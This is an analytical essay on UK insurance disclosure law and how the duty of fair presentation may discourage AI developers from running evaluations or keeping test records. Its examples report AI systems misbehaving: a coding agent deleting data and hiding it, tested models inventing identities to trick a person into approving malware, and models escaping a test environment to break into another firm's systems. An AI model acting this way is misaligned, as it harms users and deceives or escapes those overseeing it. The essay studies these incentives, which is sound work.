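# Insurance disclosure duties and the incentive for AI firms not to test

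## Insurance for AI firms and the question about testing

A business that buys insurance has to tell the insurer what it knows about the risk, and it can lose its cover if it does not. A company that builds AI models learns much of this from tests, and it decides which tests to run. For example, six weeks before a developer's liability policy comes up for renewal, its engineers might propose an evaluation that could show its coding agent deleting customers' data and then hiding the deletion. If the agent does this in the evaluation, the company will have to disclose an awkward finding to its insurer. Skipping the evaluation would let the company renew without such a finding to disclose, but the agent would be just as dangerous.

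### How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays when the law requires the policyholder to compensate someone else, so demand for it depends on liability law. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) identify four relevant parts of US law: negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), strict liability for defective products, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and an employer's liability for its employees, which courts might extend to AI agents. When a model causes harm because it was not capable enough, or because it pursued goals its user did not share, they expect the liability to fall mostly on developers and providers.

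Contracts then shift some of the risk to deployers, the firms that use someone else's model in their own business or products. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard terms cap what the company owes a business customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A deployer therefore keeps a good part of the risk and faces its own version of the question about testing.

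An underwriter decides whether an insurer takes on a risk, at what price and on what terms. The price starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost the insurer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the underwriter puts the chance of a claim against the developer next year at 2 per cent and the cost at £10 million. The expected loss is £200,000. The insurer also has expenses, needs capital for bad years and wants a profit, so it adds a 40 per cent margin and charges a premium of £280,000. The engineers then run the evaluation, the agent deletes the data, and the underwriter raises the estimated chance of a claim to 6 per cent. The expected loss becomes £600,000 and the premium £840,000. Unless the developer can fix the behaviour before renewal, the finding costs it £560,000 a year. The underwriter might also refuse to cover data-deletion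 claims, or refuse to insure the developer at all.

For fires and car accidents, underwriters take these probabilities from long records of past claims. AI has no such record, and an old one would be of limited use for a technology that changes this fast. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers use evaluation scores as a substitute, together with data on how much a customer uses its AI system. The insurer would adjust the price for the system's safeguards and the customer's sector, then add something for the danger that many policyholders suffer losses at once because they all rely on the same model. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance. That bears on how to read the group's estimates of the market too.)

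Whatever the method, the applicant holds most of the facts. CSIS describes two familiar results: adverse selection, in which the firms with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover, and moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care once it has cover. An insurer that can see inside the firm can price for both, but few insurers have that access. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and reported that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data on it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is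 only suggestive.

Insurers have even less information about the most advanced models. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks left the market unable to evaluate such models at all. Insurance law addresses this imbalance of information by placing a burden on the applicant. In the United Kingdom, this is the duty of fair presentation, which requires the business to disclose the risk fairly before the contract is made.

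### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. It produces a score and transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of what the model wrote and did. Testers usually also write a report explaining how they set up the runs and how they interpret the outcome. According to a CSIS summary, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, a score of about 8 per cent. Transcripts show what happened in each run, such as one in which a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that concealed malware.

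An underwriter would have trouble with the score on its own. Nobody can work out from 8 per cent of test runs how many customers will suffer a loss without knowing how often ordinary use resembles the test. The transcript of the invented identities shows that the model can behave this way, whatever the rate, and a claimant's lawyer could present it in court.

Much of this material stays inside the firms. A researcher on the AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents on the market, says that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*).

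Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with their guardrails switched off, escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A developer may therefore have a safety reason to delay an evaluation, apart from any concern about what its insurer would learn.

### The market in late 2026

Most AI developers hold the usual corporate insurance policies rather than a dedicated AI policy, so an AI loss is insured only if one of those policies covers it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, and the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* discuss the main policies.

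| Policy | How an AI loss might come under it | What the insurer might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Technology errors and omissions (in the UK, a form of professional indemnity) | A customer sues over an agent's mistake | Whether the firm itself did something wrong; a "rogue" agent is probably not enough |
| General liability (in the UK, public liability) | A stranger suffers injury or property damage | Whether the harm was an accident of the kind the policy covers |
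| Cyber | An AI tool exposes data that the firm holds | Whether the policy extends to an attack by the firm's own agent on somebody else |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Shareholders say the board ignored or misdescribed an AI risk | Whether an exclusion for misconduct or for AI applies |

Many of these policies neither promise to cover AI losses nor exclude them, which insurers call "silent" cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and D&O policies. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry think warnings about silent cover are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The 90 per cent figure is best treated as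 a rough estimate.

Sources differ on whether insurers would pay for AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to respond to most or all of the AI losses seen so far. But a table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compares 14 types of AI risk with eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because a loss that seven policies exclude may still fall under the eighth.

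Silent cover matters for the question about testing because the insurer may not have charged for the AI risk or asked about it. The underwriter could first learn of the problem from a bad evaluation result.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three optional standard exclusions to their general liability policies, written by Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts forms for much of the industry. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 is limited to personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work. The phrase "arising out of" is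 broad, and one National Law Review article warns that an insurer may not need to show that AI was the only cause of the loss. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

It is still unclear how many policyholders these exclusions affect. US state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to press reports that CSIS cites. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) notes that it may not become clear how widely the exclusions are used until policies come up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go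 elsewhere. Where an exclusion applies, a developer has little AI cover left to lose by being frank with its insurer.

A small group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla sells liability cover with a limit of $25 million per customer, and AIUC sells it with a limit of $50 million. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue 14 such products and endorsements in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, though they relied on insurers' public statements and warn that the contracts may cover less. Not every product is open to developers. Testudo, which began writing policies in January 2026, planned at launch to exclude developers, reasoning that ordinary technology errors and omissions policies already covered them. Leung and colleagues are less sure, noting that those policies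 often exclude or under-insure AI that a firm builds itself. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a Cowbell policy, on sale from January 2027, for small and medium-sized US firms that use AI agents.

*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that specialist insurers often base their coverage decisions on simulated tests of the AI system. A developer may therefore have to test its system to get this kind of cover, whereas a developer with a silent policy, one that doesn't mention AI, may never have been asked for a test.

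The largest developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance to cover what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks but faces claims for billions, and Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. CSIS says both firms have reportedly looked into captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. A captive has less reason to worry that its parent is hiding something, but any outside reinsurer that takes on part of the risk would still depend on what the parent tells it. Relative to everything else at stake, losing a policy would hurt firms of this size less than it would hurt a start-up.

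### Four kinds of conduct

Suppose the developer with the coding agent doesn't want its insurer to hear about deleted data. It could prevent that in several ways, which discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish.

An AI firm can decline to test its agent. Nobody in the company then learns whether the agent deletes data, and no document records it. This is strategic ignorance if the firm declines in order to avoid the consequences of knowing, but an ordinary budget decision if it declines because the evaluation would take two engineers a month. An outsider may be unable to tell which reason applied.

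An AI firm can test its system and keep no records. Its engineers might watch an agent delete data, tell their manager in person and not save the logs. Several people at the firm would then know about the deletion, but nothing would be in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, where no rule requires documentation, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It points to common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, with the example of an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible liability in a design. Such advice is usually meant to protect against lawsuits, in which the other side can demand documents, so a firm might acquire the habit without thinking about its insurer.

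An AI firm can keep a test result from senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance. The logs stay on the research team's server, and the report goes no further than the team's leader. The finance director who signs the insurance application has not heard about the result and sincerely says so. It is harder to say whether the company knew, because that depends on whose knowledge the law counts as the company's.

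The firm can also conceal the test result. In this case, the finance director, who deals with the insurer, has read the report and knowingly leaves it out or answers "no" to a question about known defects.

The differences affect the choice of remedy as well as blame. A rule requiring developers to keep test logs would address missing records but not evaluations that were never run.

The central argument is that a duty meant to inform insurers may give AI developers a reason not to run evaluations and, to a lesser degree, not to keep records. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour before renewal must either disclose it, and perhaps pay more or lose cover for it, or stay silent and risk the insurer voiding the whole policy. It can avoid this choice by never running the evaluation, because it then has nothing to disclose.

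A version of this mechanism has already come up in public. After leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls in September 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, wrote that an insurer could in some circumstances deny D&O cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the agreement. Hindustan Times reports that he meant this as a way for insurance to help enforce the agreement, but an executive might conclude that it is safer if nobody reports such issues.

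## What a business must tell its insurer, and what follows if it does not

In the United Kingdom, the *Insurance Act 2015* sets out what the developer with the data-deleting agent must tell its insurer. Its duty of fair presentation applies to all insurance contracts except consumer ones. The official *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* say that each renewal is legally a new contract, so a company with annual cover owes the duty every year. If the parties vary the policy during the year, the company must also disclose any change in the risk that is relevant to the variation. A test result that arrives the day after renewal therefore falls outside the duty until the next renewal, although the policy may have its own terms about giving notice.

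### What a fair presentation contains

The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. For a company, this covers what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and what a reasonable search would have revealed. Under the Act, circumstances include communications and information that the business has received, so an email from an outside researcher who claims to have made the agent delete data could count before anyone at the company has checked the claim.

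A business that leaves something out can still comply if it has said enough to put a prudent insurer on notice that it needs to ask more. For example, the developer might write that tests of the agent's file permissions have raised concerns and that the report is available on request. If the underwriter never asks for the report, the insurer will struggle to complain later about its contents. A statement that all AI agents make mistakes would probably not be enough, because it gives the underwriter no reason to ask about this particular agent.

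The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, this rule targets "data dumps", which overwhelm the insurer with undigested information, as well as presentations that are too brief or cryptic. One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. If a developer hands over 10,000 of them with the dangerous run somewhere in the middle, it probably hasn't made a fair presentation, even though the underwriter has the log. Someone at the company has to read the transcripts and write a usable summary, so disclosure itself takes staff time.

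Finally, the business's material statements of fact must be substantially correct, and its statements of expectation or belief must be made in good faith. If the developer writes that its agent has never deleted data in testing, this must be substantially correct, but it can write that it expects a repair to hold as long as it honestly believes so. The business can correct a mistake at any time before the contract begins.

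A business need not disclose a circumstance that reduces the risk, that the insurer already knows, ought to know or is presumed by law to know, or whose disclosure the insurer has waived. These five exceptions do not apply if the insurer asks about the circumstance.

Under the Act, an insurer "knows" only what the people deciding on the risk know, which in practice usually means the underwriter. It "ought to know" what a colleague should have passed on to the underwriter, such as a surveyor's report, and what is readily available in its own records. The law also presumes it to know what is common knowledge and what an insurer selling that type of cover to that field would reasonably be expected to know. An insurer can also waive disclosure by implication, for instance by asking questions that suggest it has no interest in anything else. Covington's *Insurance Recovery UK EMEA Case Law Snapshot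 2025* (2026) lists *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, a High Court decision about insolvency questions, as a recent case on implied waiver.

Much of this carries over from the Marine Insurance Act 1906, which courts also applied to other kinds of insurance. The largest change, which has applied to new contracts since August 2016, is to the remedies for a breach. The only remedy under the 1906 Act was avoidance, which let an insurer treat the whole policy as if it had never existed, even if the omission was honest and full disclosure would have raised the premium only a little.

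### Materiality and inducement

An insurer has a remedy only if it proves both materiality and inducement. A circumstance is material if it would influence a hypothetical prudent insurer's judgement about whether to take the risk and on what terms. To prove inducement, the insurer that sold the policy must show that it would itself have refused the contract, or agreed to it only on different terms, if the business had made a fair presentation.

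Whether a fact would matter to a prudent insurer and whether it mattered to the actual insurer are separate questions. Suppose the developer fails to mention the deleted data, which a prudent insurer would certainly have wanted to know about. But the actual insurer was trying to win market share, and its emails show that it was signing up every AI firm at the same price without reading the applications. The omission was material, but it made no difference to this insurer, which therefore has no remedy. Suppose instead that another insurer privately refuses any company whose engineers use a particular programming language. If no prudent insurer would care about the language, the developer need not volunteer it, even though it would have mattered to this insurer.

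Materiality is the easier of the two to prove. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) summarises the test that the Commercial Court in London set out in the 2024 case *Delos Shipholding v Allianz*. The insurer does not have to show that the missing fact would have been decisive, only that the underwriter would have wanted to take it into account. (The insurer in *Delos* still lost. As Covington reports, the Court of Appeal held in 2025 that the knowledge of the company's sole nominee director did not count as the company's.)

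The Act gives examples of things that may be material, including unusual facts about the risk and any particular concern that led the business to seek cover. The second example could apply to a developer that seeks AI insurance because an evaluation alarmed its engineers.

### *Cometsambre*: five fires and no claims

In July 2026, the Commercial Court applied these tests to a company that had a worrying record but no claims. Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, had been chartering ships to carry scrap from Ghent since 2008. It bought charterers' liability insurance, which covers what a charterer may owe if its cargo damages the ship. An Antwerp agency, AMICA, arranged the cover on behalf of Lloyd's Insurance Company. Cometsambre had originally described its scrap as clean and non-dangerous, which an underwriter would take to mean a low risk of fire. AMICA renewed the policy on almost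 identical terms from 2010 to 2022.

After about twelve years without a fire, Cometsambre had five between May 2020 and October 2021, three on ships and two in piles of scrap on the quay. None led to a claim, and Cometsambre did not tell its insurer, AMICA, about them before the 2022 renewal. That June, the *Lowlands Mimosa* caught fire while loading Cometsambre's scrap, and Cometsambre faced a large claim for the damage. AMICA refused to pay and avoided the policy. Hill Dickinson reports that AMICA cited ten fires since 2014 when it refused, but the court's reasoning concerned the later five.

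Cometsambre argued that the fires were not material because they had produced no claims, and that fires on a quay had nothing to do with a policy about ships. Mr Justice Butcher rejected both points. According to CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy for failure to disclose*, he agreed with the insurer's expert that any fire on a chartered ship would interest a prudent underwriter, even if no claim followed, because a fire is a "paradigm example" of an incident that can lead to a very large claim. The scrap on the quay was waiting to go on board, so it was only luck that it caught fire before loading. HFW's briefing *Insurance Act 2015* (2026) adds that the court also considered five fires in 18 months, after twelve years with none, to be a change in the risk that had to be disclosed, whatever its cause.

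Cometsambre also tried to put some of the responsibility on the insurer. It said any underwriter should know that scrap metal can burn, and that AMICA had not sent a new questionnaire at renewal. The only questionnaire, from 2008, had asked about past claims but not incidents. The judge called the first argument an improper attempt to reverse the burden of disclosure. An underwriter who knew that scrap can burn would not have known from this that Cometsambre's scrap had begun burning much more often. The questionnaire did not amount to a waiver either, because Cometsambre's own broker had written it.

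The remaining issue was inducement. AMICA's underwriter testified that he would have refused to renew at any price. Edwin Coe's *The Commercial Court's Warning on Fair Presentation of Risk* gives the premium as $7,000 to $8,000 (HFW puts it at about $10,000), the cost of each survey as $3,000 to $4,000, and the commission as a few hundred dollars at most. HFW reports that after five fires without a claim, a prudent underwriter would not have wanted to face a "sixth bullet".

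An underwriter facing a large claim has a motive to say this, and may honestly come to believe it. The judge therefore treated the evidence with "healthy scepticism", as Edwin Coe quotes, and compared AMICA's treatment of another scrap exporter, which had suffered two fires and kept its cover. Mills & Reeve's *Duty of fair presentation* (2026) lists the differences: the other exporter had disclosed its fires, which were probably caused by hot work such as welding; a survey had found nothing wrong with its cargo; and it paid six times as much premium. The judge found the underwriter's account reliable.

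Cometsambre might have done better if AMICA had heard about each fire as it happened and sent a surveyor. But the judge held that the right comparison was with disclosure of all five fires at the 2022 renewal, when a survey was no longer realistic. He upheld the avoidance. The breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, so the insurer had to return the premium, but Cometsambre received nothing towards the *Lowlands Mimosa* claim.

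The decision should worry a developer that regards a test finding as irrelevant because no customer has complained. But the other exporter's experience suggests that an insurer may tolerate a bad event if it hears about it early and sees a credible explanation. HFW, whose lawyers acted for the winning insurer, describes the case as a rare success for underwriters on this defence.

### Which evaluation results are material?

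*Cometsambre* concerned fires and not software, so applying it to AI evaluations is a matter of inference.

Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer's database in one of 10,000 test runs and behaves well in the rest. If customers give the agent a million similar tasks a year, that rate implies about 100 deletions. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, or from two or three deletions a year to about 560. The test result is probably material, because materiality requires only that an underwriter pricing the policy would want to take it into account.

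Inducement would be harder to show. CMS says that a single isolated incident may not change an underwriter's view, but a cluster after a long quiet period probably will. An insurer might have to admit that it would have renewed at the same price even if it had known about one bad run. Its case would be much stronger if the previous version of the agent had deleted nothing in 10,000 runs and the new version had made five deletions.

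**A near miss that harmed nobody.** Suppose the agent deletes a real customer's files, but an engineer restores them from a backup before the customer notices. This closely resembles a fire that led to no claim, and the developer should expect a court to consider it material. Deleting dummy files in a test environment is more like a fire on the quay, if the agent was set up as customers would use it. The comparison is weaker if the testers switched off the safeguards and spent a week provoking the agent. An underwriter would then want to know whether the same thing could happen with the safeguards on, and the developer would do well to include the answer in its disclosure.

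Suppose the test logs show a deletion, which two engineers attribute to a fault in the test software and a third attributes to the agent. The company does not know whether it has found a dangerous behaviour. English courts have faced a similar problem with allegations of wrongdoing that might have been false.

In *Brotherton v Aseguradora Colseguros* (2003), Colombian insurers had insured a bank and then bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) in London. According to Insurance Times, Colombian media had widely reported allegations of corruption against the bank's president and other executives, but the insurers had not disclosed them to the reinsurers. When the reinsurers sought to avoid the policy, the insurers wanted to prove in court that the allegations were baseless.

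An earlier decision, *The Grecia Express* (2002), offered them some support. According to vLex's *Reinsureds Required to Disclose Allegations to their Reinsurers*, the Commercial Court said in that case that an insurer could not avoid a policy over undisclosed allegations of deliberately sinking ships if the policyholder could prove the allegations false. The Court of Appeal rejected this approach. According to Mondaq (2003), it held that the duty depends on what the policyholder knew when it bought the cover, and that a court deciding whether the avoidance is valid will not admit evidence that emerged afterwards. Not every rumour is necessarily material, however. Insurance Law Monthly's *Reliance on disproved facts* notes that Lord Justice Mance's leading judgment discusses when rumours become material facts.

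An underwriter has to price a policy on the information available that day, and an unresolved allegation of fraud affects the price whether or not it turns out to be true. If the policyholder could always go to trial years later over whether the allegation was true, it would have less reason to disclose it at the start. There is also a good argument on the other side, because a policyholder can lose its cover over something that never happened. The 1906 Act governed *Brotherton*, but the present definition of materiality derives from that Act and the duty still applies before the contract begins, so materiality is probably still judged as of that time.

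So the ambiguous log may be material even if the engineers later trace the deletion to a fault in the test software. Frequent testing will produce many such false alarms, and the developer may have to disclose any that are unresolved at renewal. But if the engineers find the fault two weeks before renewal, the company can tell its insurer about the deletion and its cause together, or may have nothing material left to report. *Brotherton* therefore discourages testing just before renewal, but gives a company that already has an ambiguous result a good reason to investigate it quickly.

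**A finding already published in a system card.** A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results, usually when it releases the model. If the card reports the data deletions, the developer might assume that the law presumes its insurer to know about them. That assumption would be safest with a specialist AI insurer, which could reasonably be expected to read system cards in the ordinary course of business. It is less safe with an insurer that sells professional indemnity to all sorts of technology firms, since, according to the *Explanatory Notes*, an underwriter's insight into a customer's industry may be limited to matters relevant to the type of insurance.

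In *Brotherton v Aseguradora Colseguros SA (No 3)* (2003), the allegations had been in the newspapers, but the Commercial Court still had to consider whether the London reinsurers knew or ought to have known about the Colombian reports. The developer can easily avoid such a dispute by sending the insurer the card and pointing to the relevant page. Attaching a 200-page card without comment would invite a complaint about a data dump. A deployer that builds the model into its own product should also read the card, because a finding about the model may be material to the deployer's insurance.

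### What the insurer can do after a breach

If the insurer proves materiality and inducement, its remedy depends partly on the business's state of mind. A breach is deliberate if the business knew that it was not making a fair presentation, and reckless if it did not care whether it was. Carelessness alone does not make a breach reckless, and the insurer must prove that a breach was deliberate or reckless. All other breaches, including innocent ones, fall into a single category. A developer that took all reasonable care and still failed to make a fair presentation can therefore lose some or all of a claim.

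| What the insurer would have done after a fair presentation | Remedy for a deliberate or reckless breach | Remedy for any other breach |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the contract | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium | Avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| Agreed, but with different terms, such as an exclusion | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium | Apply those terms as if they had been in the policy from the start |
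| Agreed, but at a higher premium | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium | Reduce the claim in proportion to the underpaid premium |
| Agreed to exactly the same contract | None | None |

The reduction in the third row follows a formula in Schedule 1 of the *Insurance Act 2015*. The insurer need pay only X per cent of what it would otherwise have owed, where:

X = (premium actually charged ÷ higher premium) × 100

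Suppose the developer paid a premium of £400,000, but the insurer would have charged £1 million if it had known about the data deletions. A customer then suffers a covered loss of £20 million. Because the developer paid 40% of the higher premium, the insurer pays 40% of the loss, or £8 million, and the developer must pay the other £12 million.

The percentage applies to what the insurer would have owed under the policy, which may be less than the whole loss. If the policy had a limit of £10 million, the insurer would pay 40 per cent of that, or £4 million. An insurer can also apply different terms and reduce the payment as well. If it would have charged £1 million and made the developer bear the first £2 million of any loss, it owes 40 per cent of the remaining £18 million, or £7.2 million. If it would have excluded data deletion, it owes nothing for this claim, though the policy remains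 in force for other losses.

These are default rules. An insurer can write harsher remedies into a business policy, including avoidance for an innocent breach, if the term is clear about its effect and the insurer draws it to the buyer's attention beforehand.

### The choice between disclosing and concealing

The graduated scale affects a developer that already has the finding and must decide whether to report it. The table shows the developer's average cost for the coming year, assuming the same premiums and a 4 per cent chance of a £20 million claim in that year. These figures are again invented.

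| What happens | Premium | Average uninsured loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses the finding | £1 million | £0 | £1 million |
| It conceals the finding, and the insurer never finds out | £400,000 | £0 | £400,000 |
| It conceals the finding, and the insurer cuts the claim to 40 per cent | £400,000 | £480,000 | £880,000 |
| It conceals the finding, and the insurer proves a deliberate breach | £400,000 | £800,000 | £1.2 million |

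The third row is cheaper than disclosure because a proportionate reduction is not really a penalty. The developer paid £400,000 for £8 million of cover, or 5p per pound, the same rate it would have paid for the full £20 million at a premium of £1 million. This is a fair outcome for an honest mistake. But a developer that conceals information and passes it off as a mistake gets a smaller policy at the ordinary price, and some chance that the insurer never notices and pays in full.

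Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether the insurer can prove what the developer knew. On these figures, even if the insurer discovered every omission after a claim, it would have to prove a deliberate or reckless breach in more than three of every eight cases before concealment cost more on average than disclosure. The best proof would be the developer's own records, such as an email sending the test report to the finance director. Careful records make a breach easier to prove, which may give a dishonest company a reason to keep fewer.

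However, firms buy insurance mainly to protect themselves from losses they might not survive, and averages don't reflect this. A start-up might not survive having to pay £12 million, so it might be willing to pay an extra £120,000 a year on average to be certain of full cover. The largest developers have less reason to pay for that certainty.

Honest disclosure failures are much less dangerous under the scale than under the 1906 Act. A developer that tests extensively and overlooks one bad result no longer risks losing the whole policy if the insurer would merely have charged more. This weakens the argument that fear of avoidance discourages testing, at least for findings with a moderate effect on price. The change also helps developers that conceal results, because under the old law an insurer could avoid the policy without proving anything about the policyholder's state of mind.

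The scale gives much less protection if the insurer would have refused the risk or excluded it. That happened in *Cometsambre* and could easily happen with AI, where insurers have little claims data and already have exclusions available. An underwriter who says "I would have excluded this agent" may be quite believable. The developer would then receive nothing, even if its omission was innocent, just as under the 1906 Act.

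A developer also has little to lose under the Act by concealing a behaviour so dangerous that no insurer would cover it. If it discloses the behaviour, it has no insurance but keeps the £400,000 premium. If it conceals the behaviour and the insurer later proves that it did so deliberately, it has no insurance and loses the premium. The extra penalty under the Act is therefore only £400,000, while a concealment that goes unnoticed could bring in £20 million. Concealment may also amount to fraud, with consequences outside the Act, and the developer loses the warning that a refusal would have given it to repair the agent before release. But the insurance penalty by itself is weakest for the findings that an insurer would most want to know about.

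## What a company knows, ought to know and avoids finding out

The duty of fair presentation covers what a company knows, what a reasonable search would have revealed, and what somebody senior suspected but chose not to check. Whether a developer can protect its cover by not testing depends on how far these rules reach.

The rules exist because a large company's knowledge is spread among many people. In 2012, the Law Commissions, official bodies that propose law reforms for England and Wales and for Scotland, asked whether a vast international organisation could reasonably know everything that each of its employees knows (their statement is in Wired-Gov's *Reforming the duty of disclosure in business insurance*). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Disclosure and misrepresentation*, they proposed treating a company as knowing what its board and the people who arrange its insurance know,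 plus whatever reasonable and proportionate enquiries would uncover. Parliament adopted a similar scheme in 2015.

### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 4(3) of the *Insurance Act 2015*, a company knows only what is known to at least one member of its senior management or one individual responsible for its insurance. Senior management means the people with a significant part in deciding how to run or organise the company's activities.

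The people responsible for insurance are those who take part in buying it on the company's behalf, including outside agents. The *Explanatory Notes* give as examples a risk manager, a broker and any employee who helps to collect data. If the finance director asks an engineer on the safety team to complete the technical part of the application, the engineer arguably fits the last example and becomes responsible for the insurance. The company would then know everything material that the engineer knows, including results that the form doesn't mention.

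There are two exceptions. If the developer's broker also acts for a rival AI firm, the Act does not treat the developer as knowing the rival's confidential information. The Act also keeps an older rule that a company is not automatically treated as knowing about a fraud its own officer commits against it. This rule might cover a research director who faked a safety score to earn a bonus. It is less clear whether it would also cover the bad test result that the fake score replaced.

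Under section 4(6), a company also "ought to know" whatever "should reasonably have been revealed by a reasonable search" of the information available to it. Under section 4(7), this can include information held by others, such as the company's agents. Reed Smith's *The Insurance Act 2015* (2016) describes this as a positive obligation to search. The *Explanatory Notes* say companies should question their staff where that is reasonable, but suggest that a search may not be expected to reveal an employee's admission of negligence.

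### *Delos*: the director whom nobody asked

The Court of Appeal has given the fullest guidance on these provisions in *Delos Shipholding SA & Ors v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE* (2025). Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Win Win* notes that few cases under the Act have gone to judgment, and Insurance Law Monthly calls *Delos* the first detailed appellate treatment of what "knowledge" means in the Act.

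In February 2019, the bulk carrier *Win Win* anchored near Singapore, just inside Indonesian waters. Ships had used the area for years without trouble, but the Indonesian navy had just begun arresting them for anchoring there without permission. It boarded the *Win Win* three days later, and the owner, Delos, did not get the ship back until January 2020. The ship's war risks policy, which had an agreed value of $37.5 million, treated six months' detention as a total loss. The insurers refused to pay, arguing among other things that Delos had failed to disclose something important when it renewed the policy in June 2018.

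Delos was a one-ship company in a group that the Moundreases, a Greek family, owned and controlled. Its sole director was a maritime lawyer who acted as a nominee, signing documents on the family's instructions. Three months before the renewal, he and three others, including a well-known shipowner, faced charges of belonging to an organised crime group and of involvement in drug trafficking. He always denied the charges, and the court heard that the case against him had since ended. Nobody else connected with the insured companies knew about the charges, so the insurers had to show either that his knowledge counted as the company's or that somebody should have asked him.

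On the first point, the insurers argued that the sole director of a company with no employees must always be part of its senior management, since nobody else could be. Lord Justice Males disagreed, saying that a court has to identify what the company does, who makes decisions about running those activities, and how significant each person's role is. Directors usually qualify because they make such decisions, but this one "simply did what he was told". Two members of the family who gave him his instructions were among the company's senior managers, and they did not need a formal position in Delos to qualify.

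An AI developer's head of safety may not sit on the board. But if the company will not release a model without her approval, she probably belongs to its senior management under this test, and the company knows what she knows. A researcher who runs the evaluations and sends her the results is probably not part of senior management. Courts are expected to read the category "relatively narrowly", according to the *Explanatory Notes*. However, the government revised an earlier version of the Notes after the Lloyd's Market Association objected that it seemed to limit the category to the board and might exclude people in more operational roles.

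The insurers also argued that, before the renewal, the group should have asked the director whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk. The trial judge had held that this would reasonably have seemed a pointless question, because the director had nothing to do with the ship's trading or insurance. The Court of Appeal held that she was entitled to conclude this. Whether a search is reasonable is an objective question, but the court considered it relevant that there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked their nominee directors such things.

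A developer could not say the same about its evaluation team, whose job is to find out how the agent fails. The court's attention to industry practice is more worrying, because if no AI firm questioned its engineers before buying insurance, each could cite the others as evidence that a reasonable search did not require such questioning.

The wording of the question matters too. The trial judge thought the director would have revealed the charges if someone had asked him directly about criminal proceedings. She was much less sure that he would have mentioned them in reply to a routine question about the risk, because he did not regard them as relevant to his work for the company. An engineer may likewise regard an agent's deletion of a test database as an ordinary bug, and is more likely to mention it if asked "Has the agent destroyed anything in testing?" than "Is there anything the insurers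 should know?"

The Court of Appeal left open whether a company loses cover if it asks the right person the right question and receives a false answer. Section 4(6) refers to what a search "should reasonably" have revealed, and on one reading the company would lose cover even though it had done everything the Act required. Males thought this might be unfair and contrary to the Act's purpose. He quoted the Law Commission's recommendation that a company should not be taken to know information withheld through negligence or fraud.

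The trial judge had found that, with full disclosure, the insurers would have required a new director and the owners would have agreed, so the insurers had no remedy. Males doubted this, again without deciding the point. On his view, a developer could not save its claim by arguing that an informed insurer would have insisted on removing the agent's permission to delete files, and that the developer would have done so.

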